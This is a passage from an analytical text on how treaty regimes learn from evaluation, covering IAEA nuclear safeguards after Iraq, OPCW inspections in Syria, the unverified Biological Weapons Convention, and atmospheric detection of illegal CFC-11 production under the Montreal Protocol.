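A forum can punish a member for breaking a clear rule without measuring the rule's effects. A court fines a speeding driver without asking how many lives the speed limit saves, and the Board judged Iran in much the same way. But somebody still has to decide whether to keep the speed limit, and that requires evidence of its effects, which fines don't provide. A forum also needs some idea of a penalty's effects to choose a sensible one, since a state under pressure may reform, as those who impose sanctions hope, or leave the treaty, as North Korea did.

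Measuring results also tempts people to manipulate the measurements. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. Social scientists call this *Campbell's law*. One of his examples came from President Nixon's campaign against crime. Police in Washington, D.C. could make serious crime appear to fall by valuing stolen goods at just under $50, which moved a theft into a less serious category.

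Money laundering rules carry a similar risk. The economist Előd Takáts showed with a formal model that heavier fines for failing to report suspicious payments could lead banks to report so many that investigators learn less from the reports. An evaluator who judged the rules by the number of reports would mistake this for an improvement.

Campbell's law is a serious objection to attaching large consequences to one easily altered number, but a weaker one to evaluation in general. A regime that checks only compliance also depends on numbers that people can falsify, as the Soviet whaling fleet did. Evaluators can choose evidence that is hard to fake, such as a ship's separate ballast tanks, compare several sources, or inspect without warning. They can also use some measurements only for learning, so nobody gains much by manipulating them.

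The hardest objection to answer is that people who expect blame stop telling evaluators what went wrong. Bovens describes how accountability can both help and hinder learning. The possibility of sanctions gives officials a reason to look for better methods, and others learn what works from public reviews. But overly strict control can turn an agency into a rule-bound bureaucracy, and too much attention to procedure can keep its staff from thinking about whether their work succeeds.

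Civil aviation deals with this conflict by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about liability. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

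In 1975, the US aviation regulator set up a scheme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were wary of it because the regulator could also suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

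International rules apply the same principle to air crashes. The sole purpose of an official accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, courts cannot admit the accident board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A mechanic who expects a lawyer to quote him has good reason to say little, and the same fault might then bring down another aircraft. People can still face consequences, because courts and regulators gather their own evidence and reach their own decisions.

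Treaties could copy part of this arrangement. A government that misplaced nuclear material might report the loss more readily to a body that could not refer the case to the Security Council. But the arrangement would do little about deliberate cheating. Pilots and airlines want to avoid crashes as much as investigators do, while a government with a secret weapons programme does not share the inspectors' aim.

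The IAEA's Board has sometimes been more lenient with states that disclosed their own breaches. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that the former dictatorship had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. In 2003 Libya disclosed and gave up a weapons programme. The Board reported both cases to the Security Council, but only for information. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium, and the Board made no formal finding of non-compliance. That could have been a reward for candour or a favour to an American ally. If the Board announced in advance how it would treat such disclosures, outsiders could more easily tell whether leniency was a reward or a favour, and a government considering disclosure would know what to expect.

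## How the discovery of Iraq's secret programme changed nuclear inspection

Unlike Romania and South Korea, Iraq did not report its own breaches. It worked secretly on a nuclear weapon for about a decade before the Gulf War exposed the programme. During that time, IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre twice a year and noticed nothing. The reforms that followed are one of the clearest cases of *institutional learning*, a change in an institution's rules or methods prompted by evidence of how the old ones performed.

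### What inspectors checked before 1991

Safeguards began as a way for supplier countries, mainly the United States, to check that the nuclear equipment and fuel they sold stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA took over this work after its founding in 1957, and its first safeguards document, in 1961, covered individual reactors. The NPT of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each signs a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, declares its material and facilities, and lets inspectors check the declaration.

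A state's declaration can be incorrect, because it misdescribes something it lists, or incomplete, because it leaves something out. Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked correctness, one facility at a time. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains why in his *Book Review* of Trevor Findlay's history of safeguards, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The workload was growing fast, inspectors had few techniques for finding hidden sites, and officials doubted that states would accept anything resembling police work. Officials also assumed that a secret programme would take its material from a declared facility, where inspectors would notice the loss. If that failed, they hoped national intelligence services would alert them.

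The agency had got used to not looking for undeclared material, although the agreements did not limit inspectors to what states had declared. When governments negotiated the model text in the early 1970s, one of them proposed such a limit and the others rejected it. The text even allows *special inspections*, which can take inspectors to undeclared places.

Some arithmetic shows what this habit cost. Suppose a state declares 100 containers of uranium, five of which are really empty, and inspectors open 30 at random. The chance that they miss all five is:

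70/100 × 69/99 × 68/98 × 67/97 × 66/96 ≈ 0.16

The first fraction is the chance that one of the empty containers is among the 70 that stay closed, the second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on. Inspectors therefore find at least one empty container about 84 percent of the time. If they opened 60 containers, they would succeed 99 percent of the time. But if the state keeps more uranium in a building it never declared, inspectors would not find it even by opening all 100 containers.

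Suppose one in five cheating states takes material from declared stocks and the other four use undeclared sites. Inspectors who detect 84 percent of diversions from declared stocks would catch about 17 percent of all the cheating states, and even perfect checks on those stocks would catch only 20 percent. An agency could meet its 84 percent target every year and still miss most of the programmes it is meant to detect.

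### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to former inspector Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Iraq did secret work in buildings that inspectors never entered. It could also do secret work in the buildings they did enter, because inspectors came predictably, in April and November. Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, describes this in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from an American national laboratory.

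After the war, the UN Security Council's Resolution 687 gave the IAEA powers that no ordinary agreement gives it. Its inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, question anyone and demand any document, which Baute calls "dream conditions for verification".

The first team arrived in May 1991 and quickly located most of the uranium that Iraq had declared before the war. Iraqi staff had buried the most sensitive fuel in farmland during the bombing, and they showed the inspectors where. But the team could not find a secret programme. Someone had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had gone on there. Iraq claimed to make transformers at Tarmiya, but the inspectors noticed that the site had drawn far more electricity than a transformer factory would need.

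Intelligence from governments then changed the search. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs just after the inspectors had left. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and evidence began to emerge of a programme to enrich uranium with *calutrons*. These machines use huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The United States had given them up in the 1940s.

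In June a second team searched for the discs, which were the magnets. Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

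On 7 July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported before. In September inspectors seized a progress report on weapon design from an office building in Baghdad. They spent several days in the car park because Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the documents.

Robert Kelley, who helped to run the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have discovered the enrichment plants without American experts and satellite images. Nobody at the agency's headquarters knew about the weapon programme. Its ordinary inspectors were still useful. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first mission, explains in another of the PNNL interviews that he built the operation around the existing safeguards department because its staff already knew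 how to work as a team and measure nuclear material. The UN's new missile and chemical weapons teams had no such staff, and Thorne notes that they took longer to get started.

### Two kinds of learning

In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished between two ways of responding to a failure. In *single-loop learning*, an organisation corrects errors within its existing rules. In *double-loop learning*, it changes the rules or the assumptions behind them. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects an error within a rule when it turns on the heating in a cold room, while a person who decides that 20 degrees was the wrong setting changes the rule.

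If the IAEA had reacted to Iraq by opening 60 containers instead of 30, that would have been single-loop learning. The agency also did some learning of this kind. Inspectors in Iraq took samples of tiny particles, and a few falsely suggested secret work because they had been contaminated at the IAEA. The agency later introduced strict procedures for handling samples.

The larger change began when the agency stopped assuming that inspecting declared sites was enough. Between 1991 and 1993 its Board of Governors confirmed several times that existing agreements obliged inspectors to check whether declarations were complete. The director general, Hans Blix, argued that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly and needed outside information, including from intelligence services, which they should examine critically. In 1993 the agency used satellite images from a member state to choose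 two undeclared sites in North Korea for a special inspection, but North Korea refused to open them.

At the end of 1993 the agency began a reform programme known as "93+2", after the year it started and its planned length of two years. In February 1995 Blix gave the Board an overview of the possible measures that set out the costs and benefits of each and whether it would need new legal powers.

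The most important measure that needed no new powers was to evaluate each state as a whole. Inspectors had judged each facility separately, but now analysts would check whether everything the agency knew about a country made sense together. For example, they would ask questions if a mine produced more uranium than the country's declared plants could account for, even if the records at each plant were perfect.

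Measures that needed new powers went into the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997. States that accept it must tell the agency more about their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. The protocol still gives inspectors much less access than they had in Iraq, and Baute objects to press reports that describe it as allowing access "anytime, anywhere".

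| | Routine practice before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol | Iraq under Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where inspectors go** | Agreed points in declared facilities | Also undeclared places, within agreed limits | Anywhere |
| **What they learn from the state** | Its declared material and the design of its facilities | Also wider information about its nuclear industry | Any document, and interviews with anyone |
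| **Why the state accepts** | It joined the NPT | It chose to sign the Protocol | It had lost a war |

The case doesn't fit the two categories perfectly. The Protocol was a new rule, but the most basic change was to look for what a state had left out, and that only required the agency to use a rule from the 1970s. An organisation can apparently need double-loop learning to start following its own founding documents.

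The agency has kept refining the method. Its analysts now map the *acquisition paths* by which a country could get material for a bomb, including steps at sites it has not declared. They sort the paths into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors concentrate on the quickest paths and those involving the most sensitive material. By June 2025 the agency had applied the latest version to 45 states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

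That document calls the results "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". These are good qualities, but the pre-1991 inspections could have had all of them. These qualities don't show how likely inspectors are to find a hidden plant. That likelihood is hard to measure when nobody knows which states are hiding one.

### Who remains outside

As of 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 others, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Iran, had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Another four states, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan, had no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

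Iran applied the Protocol under its 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Protocol, and a planned nuclear agreement with the United States would allow short-notice inspections only at declared sites. The agency's current head, Rafael Grossi, called these terms "very satisfactory" in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Grossi is also running for UN secretary-general and needs Washington to support him, or at least not oppose him. The terms may be the best anyone could get, but they would leave the same gap in access to undeclared sites that Iraq used.

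A few governments argue that the IAEA has no right to check whether a state's declaration is complete unless the state has a Protocol. The agency rejects this and looks for signs of undeclared activity in every state with a comprehensive agreement. But as a matter of policy, it does not certify that a state has no undeclared material unless the Protocol is in force there. For other states, its yearly conclusion covers only what they have declared.

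Even when a country has signed the Protocol, the IAEA can't always rule out undeclared nuclear material. For 2024 the agency reached its *broader conclusion*, that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material. The broader conclusion can also be wrong. The agency had drawn it for Iraq by 2012, and two years later some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul. The conclusion is supposed to rule out such omissions, even ones that are nothing like a weapons programme.

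### Did evaluation produce the reform?

A sceptic could say that evaluation had little to do with the change, because years of routine inspection and reporting had not exposed the flaw. The evidence came from a war, foreign intelligence, and powers that no government would grant voluntarily. *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, a summary by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports Findlay's observation at his book launch that major shifts in an organisation's culture often result from shocks. If that is generally true, an institution can do little to learn except wait for a disaster that it may not survive.

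On a more favourable reading, deliberate study still mattered, because without it the agency might have reformed the wrong things. The war revealed that inspectors had missed a large programme, but not which of many possible changes would catch the next one. To work that out, people had to reconstruct how Iraq had bought its equipment and hidden its plants, and then compare remedies. They did not always agree. Baute counts particle samples among the techniques that exposed the programme, while Kelley thinks they added little in Iraq, apart from a survey of waterways that helped to rule out secret plutonium production.

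Somebody might also have found the flaw in peacetime. Baute says published sources in the late 1980s clearly showed Iraq's interest in centrifuges, another way of enriching uranium, because it was shopping for parts around the world. Some intelligence services also knew. The agency could have asked Iraq about this without new powers, though Baute thinks it would have uncovered only part of the programme. Iraq had built its calutrons almost entirely on its own, in great secrecy.

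A review of the inspection method could plausibly have found the problem years earlier, since a map of Tuwaitha was enough to show that inspectors never saw most of the site. But a review probably could not have created the political will to fix it. That may have required the shock of discovering Iraq's secret programme. Officials had held back partly because they expected governments to refuse, but after 1991 the governments themselves asked for more.

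The lesson was also only partly learned. In 2003 the world discovered that Libya had been buying centrifuge parts, many of them made by a company in Malaysia. Safeguards had missed the trade completely because it involved no nuclear material. Libya had no Protocol in force then, so the case is not a fair test of it. But Kelley, who inspected Libya the following year, describes how inspectors found furnaces in its missile factories that engineers could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb. The agency added the factories to its inspection list but removed them almost immediately because they did not process nuclear material. Kelley also says that the agency has barely used special inspections, apart from those in Romania and North Korea, and has in effect forfeited the right to them.

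### What people forgot before 2003

In 1991 almost everyone expected the work in Iraq to take a few months, and Resolution 687 set its deadlines in days. According to Baute's *Timeline Iraq* (2004), so many staff left at the end of 1993 that only the team's leader remained to provide continuity. The newcomers had to rebuild the team's knowledge, and they put much of it into databases. By 2002 almost all the senior staff had left again, but this time their successors had good records. Baute credits the lesson of 1994 with much of their success.

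The agency took less care of its files on South Africa, which in 1993 invited inspectors to confirm that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. Kelley, who carried out the weapons part of that investigation, reports that the agency lost its day-to-day records in the late 1990s and that someone shredded those that turned up in 2008.

The early inspection teams in Iraq feared they would have to leave before finishing, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and blew up buildings without examining them properly. As a result, some information about Iraq's programme never reached the files. When inspectors later asked what one of the buildings had been for, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known, since they had blown it up.

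The US government also lost knowledge of the Iraqi programme. In 1995 Kelley, by then back at an American weapons laboratory, tried to interest government agencies in a history of it, but they considered the programme dead. By 2002 new American analysts were starting almost from scratch, often using intelligence from the 1980s that inspectors had dealt with long before.

Iraq had no inspectors between December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed the country, and November 2002. The agency monitored events as well as it could from outside. In 2002 informants suggested that nuclear equipment had replaced the generators in an underground power station near Mosul. A heat-sensing satellite image showed that the station's hilltop reservoir was still as cold as water from the bottom of the dam, so the pumps were evidently running as usual. But most claims were harder to check from space.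 Baute writes that people took even the most pessimistic speculation at face value because there were no inspections to contradict it.

When the inspectors returned, they carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites in just over three months. The US government had argued that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors examined the records of Iraqi trading companies and found that the tubes were for rockets, and that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, told the Security Council that there was no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He added that the agency needed more time to finish investigating the years without inspections, but the US-led invasion began within two weeks.

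The Iraq Survey Group, a large American intelligence operation, searched the country after the invasion and confirmed virtually all of the agency's nuclear findings. Baute and Kelley both helped run the inspections and could be expected to defend them, so it matters that the confirmation came from the government that had disbelieved the findings.

Baute thinks part of the trouble was that hardly anyone had heard of the agency's earlier success. Its reports to the Council were thorough but dull, and by 2002 many of the officials who had read them had changed jobs.

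A correct finding can also fail to persuade people who were nearly certain of the opposite. Suppose inspectors would find a revived programme 90 percent of the time if it existed, and they find nothing. Someone who initially put the chance of a programme at 50 percent should now put it at about 9 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent should still put it at about 47 percent, and might consider that too high to accept. More months of inspection would have brought their estimates closer together. Kelley, however, believes that the United States was determined to go to war anyway, in which case no report from the inspectors would have prevented it.

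## What could be learned about the chemical, biological and ozone regimes

The IAEA found out what its inspections were missing only after a war. The chemical weapons, biological weapons and ozone regimes differ widely in how much can be learned in peacetime about how well they work. The chemical weapons regime has a large inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), while the biological weapons regime has none. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, scientists can check part of what governments report by measuring gases in the air.

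| | Main evidence | Who assesses it | How members act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical weapons** | Members' declarations, inspections and laboratory samples | OPCW staff, who report to a council of 41 states | Usually by consensus, but they can vote |
| **Biological weapons** | Annual reports that members write about their own laboratories | The members, at conferences about every five years | By consensus |
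| **Ozone** | Members' yearly figures on production and trade, and scientists' air measurements | Three standing panels of experts, at least every four years | Can tighten existing controls by a two-thirds vote |

### Chemical weapons: what the tonnage leaves out

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last chemical munition in the declared American stockpile. No other OPCW member had any declared stocks left. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997.

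That number reliably measures destruction because inspectors were at the plants and checked what went in. It also shows that destruction ran late. The convention allowed ten years, with a possible extension to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

The 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a poor measure of what the convention caused. In 1985 Congress ordered the US army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both would have cut to 5,000 anyway, they would have destroyed 58,000 tonnes without the convention. The convention would then account for only about 14,000 tonnes of the total. The true figure could be far higher, since the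 1990 agreement never took effect and Russia needed foreign money to build its destruction plants.

A dangerous secret stock could also leave the total almost unchanged. If a member had hidden ten tonnes of sarin, the world would still have destroyed 99.99 percent of its chemical weapons by weight. But ten tonnes would fill more than 150 rockets of the larger type that UN investigators found after the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, which held about 56 litres each.

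Russia's case shows that confirming the destruction of a country's declared chemical weapons does not settle whether it has others. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility. Novichoks were not then on the convention's lists of chemicals that members must declare. Members added them in 2019, the first change to the lists.

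### Syria's incomplete declaration

The attack on Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, agreed to join the convention and give up his stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all of them, so Syria had a perfect record on its declared stocks.

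Inspectors also compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and found discrepancies. Since 2014 they have raised 26 issues with it, of which seven were resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). For 12 years the OPCW declined to call the declaration accurate and complete. This was an improvement on the older model of inspection, under which the IAEA had raised no comparable alarm about Iraq before 1991. But the inspectors could establish only that something was missing, and could not find it while Assad's officials were hiding it.

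Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. Syria's UN envoy said in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) that by June 2026 the government had supported 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May, a team searching undeclared sites found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions it had seen destroyed since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

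The search in Syria is far from over. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved, but by May its teams had visited just over 20. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them, and the army opened an investigation. France told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

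At first the OPCW's investigators could say whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. A joint body with the UN named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. Because no state has a veto under the convention, its members were able to give the OPCW the power to identify perpetrators in June 2018, by a vote of 82 to 24. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017.

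The Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and fill the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state. The penalty was tiny compared with the offence. The team's findings can't have deterred many attacks either, because nearly all the known ones came before it published anything. Its files may still be useful in court, since the OPCW passes evidence to the UN body that helps prosecutors build cases over crimes in Syria.

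Syria regained its rights in the OPCW on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required it to complete everything the Council had demanded first, and in late May it had completed none of it. But in November 2025 the members had authorised the Council to restore the rights in light of "any progress made". The Council restored them by consensus, according to Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*, a report from the Syrian state news agency. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) gives the grounds as a "significant change in circumstances". Restoring the rights seems sensible, since the officials who had lied were gone and their successors were helping. But the members also dropped their own test when it became inconvenient, and a future government under suspension might expect them to do so again.

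### The inspection nobody has requested

To find secret stocks, any member of the convention can demand a *challenge inspection*, in which inspectors go at short notice to any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can shield unrelated secrets. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper, this power is stronger than the IAEA's under the Additional Protocol.

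No member has requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. A government that requests one has to accuse another state openly and may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused state will claim it has been cleared. The threat of inspection might also deter violations so well that nobody needs to request one, as Downs argued about enforcement in general.

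Syria is evidence against that kinder reading. Western governments said for years that Assad was hiding chemical weapons, but none of them requested a challenge inspection. They had a partial excuse, because the special arrangements of 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other members identified. Still, there is no evidence about whether the right to request a challenge inspection would work. The OPCW can rehearse the technical side, but exercises cannot show whether a government would dare to make the request or whether a powerful state would let inspectors in. A 1998 US law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception.

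### Biological weapons: a breach that lasted two decades

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it signed and ratified the treaty, it started a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

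The first strong sign that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came from an accident in April 1979, when at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory in the city, but the treaty gave it no way to check. The only formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

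The American biologist Matthew Meselson considered the meat story plausible in the 1980s. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk to interview the victims' families and map where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on a single day, 2 April 1979. Meselson changed his mind once he could collect the evidence himself, 13 years after the event.

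Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

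Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been supposed to submit yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and other relevant work. Nobody checks the reports, and for most of the system's history fewer than half the members sent one. The Soviet Union took part but left its weapons out of its reports, so the system did not reveal them.

### Why the members have no inspectors

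In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American refusal to concerns about proprietary information. US officials also argued that inspections would expose American defensive research and still miss states determined to cheat.

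Biological weapons programmes can be harder to detect than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal needs large stocks, whereas a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one in days. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Around 1999 a US defence agency tested how visible such a plant would be by building a small one in Nevada from commercial equipment and producing harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. Nobody seems to have noticed until journalists wrote about it in 2001.

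False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose three of 190 members have a secret programme, and inspections expose half of the guilty states but wrongly accuse 5 percent of the innocent ones. Inspectors would expect to accuse one or two guilty states and about nine innocent ones. A second, closer investigation could clear most of the nine, but only if all of them cooperated.

Inspections might still be worth having, partly because they could help innocent states answer false accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. Both denied it, and most governments did not believe the charge. But when members of the Biological Weapons Convention met to consider it, they could not agree on any finding and had no neutral body to send to inspect the laboratories.

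Wasil and colleagues conclude from five security agreements that verification is essential, and that its absence undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet case makes this plausible, but inspectors might still have missed Biopreparat, since the OPCW had inspectors in Syria and located the bombs only after a change of government. The inspectors in Syria did put the discrepancies on record from 2014 onwards. Similar inspections in the Soviet Union might have cast official doubt on its reports years before Pasechnik defected.

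### What silence proves

Members have not confirmed any large biological weapons programme since the 1990s. How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that somebody would have noticed one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent suspicion that a certain state has a secret programme, and then hears nothing for ten years. If there was a 90 percent chance that such a programme would have been discovered in that time, the suspicion should fall to about 2 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the suspicion should fall only to about 18 percent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing.

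Biological weapons seem closer to the second case. The Soviet programme continued in secret for about two decades, and its exposure depended on defectors and the fall of the state. The US government still asserts that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. Both deny it, and outsiders have no good way to judge.

The treaty may still have done some good. No government openly claims a right to these weapons, and a state that wants them has to keep its program secret and do without open training or testing. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, when President Nixon's advisers judged them of little military use compared with the nuclear arsenal. Other governments may have gone without them for the same reason. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members on 7 December 2026 that the convention had "helped prevent this horror" for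 over 50 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He could be right, but the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the treaty prevented one. The firmest conclusion is that the treaty did not stop its largest known violator; how far it restrained other states is unknown.

Guterres was speaking to a working group that members set up in December 2022 to strengthen the convention. It was supposed to finish by the end of 2025. A year later, the convention still had no means of verifying compliance, no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for cooperation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new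 measures must cover threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as people.

### Ozone: panels that led to tighter rules

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries made a modest start by agreeing to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the negotiators made it easy to act on the results of regular reassessments. Members can use an *adjustment* to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries binds everyone. No parliament has to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it.

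One of the three panels assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses the effects of ultraviolet radiation on health and the environment. The third, made up largely of engineers and industry specialists, reports on which substitutes work and what they cost.

Members tightened the rules quickly. In 1990, soon after the panels' first reports, they agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000. In 1992, after the next assessment, they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of the transitional substitutes (HCFCs) by ten years. By the scientific panel's 2022 assessment, countries had phased out almost 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and the panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

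There is some evidence that a scientific report helped persuade DuPont, the largest CFC maker, to give up CFCs, although the timing alone does not prove it. In March 1988 DuPont told US senators that it saw no reason for a drastic cut. Later that month a panel of scientists led by NASA announced that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs. But DuPont was developing substitutes and stood to gain if everyone had to buy them, so the science was probably not its only reason.

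In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, which lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. They assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3 percent a year with no controls. This makes their result an upper limit on the protocol's effect, because the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and other governments would surely have acted once skin cancer rates climbed.

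### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

CFC-11 was a common ingredient in insulating foam. Members reported almost no production after 2006, and the ban covered every country from 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly as these wore out.

Scientists can calculate emissions without asking any government. The stock of CFC-11 in the air changes each year by the amount people emit minus the amount that sunlight destroys, so:

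emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the stock

If the atmosphere holds about 5.5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys roughly 100,000 tonnes of it a year, emissions can be calculated from the yearly change in the stock, whatever countries have reported. A fall of 46,000 tonnes means that emissions were about 54,000 tonnes, and a fall of only 33,000 tonnes means that they were about 67,000.

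In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in the concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They considered whether shifting winds or the demolition of old buildings could explain the slowdown, and concluded that global emissions had probably risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The most likely cause was unreported new production. Other gases arriving in Hawaii alongside the CFC-11 suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

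Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. The companies said it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam.

To locate the source, a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park used stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations at the stations jumped when the wind blew from a polluting area, and the team used weather models to trace where the air had come from. In May 2019 the team reported that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

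The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, prosecuted some offenders and promised better monitoring. It also said that the illegal production it had found was too small to explain the global rise. The protocol's members asked their panels to investigate. In 2021 the scientists reported that emissions had dropped back:

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
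|---|---|---|
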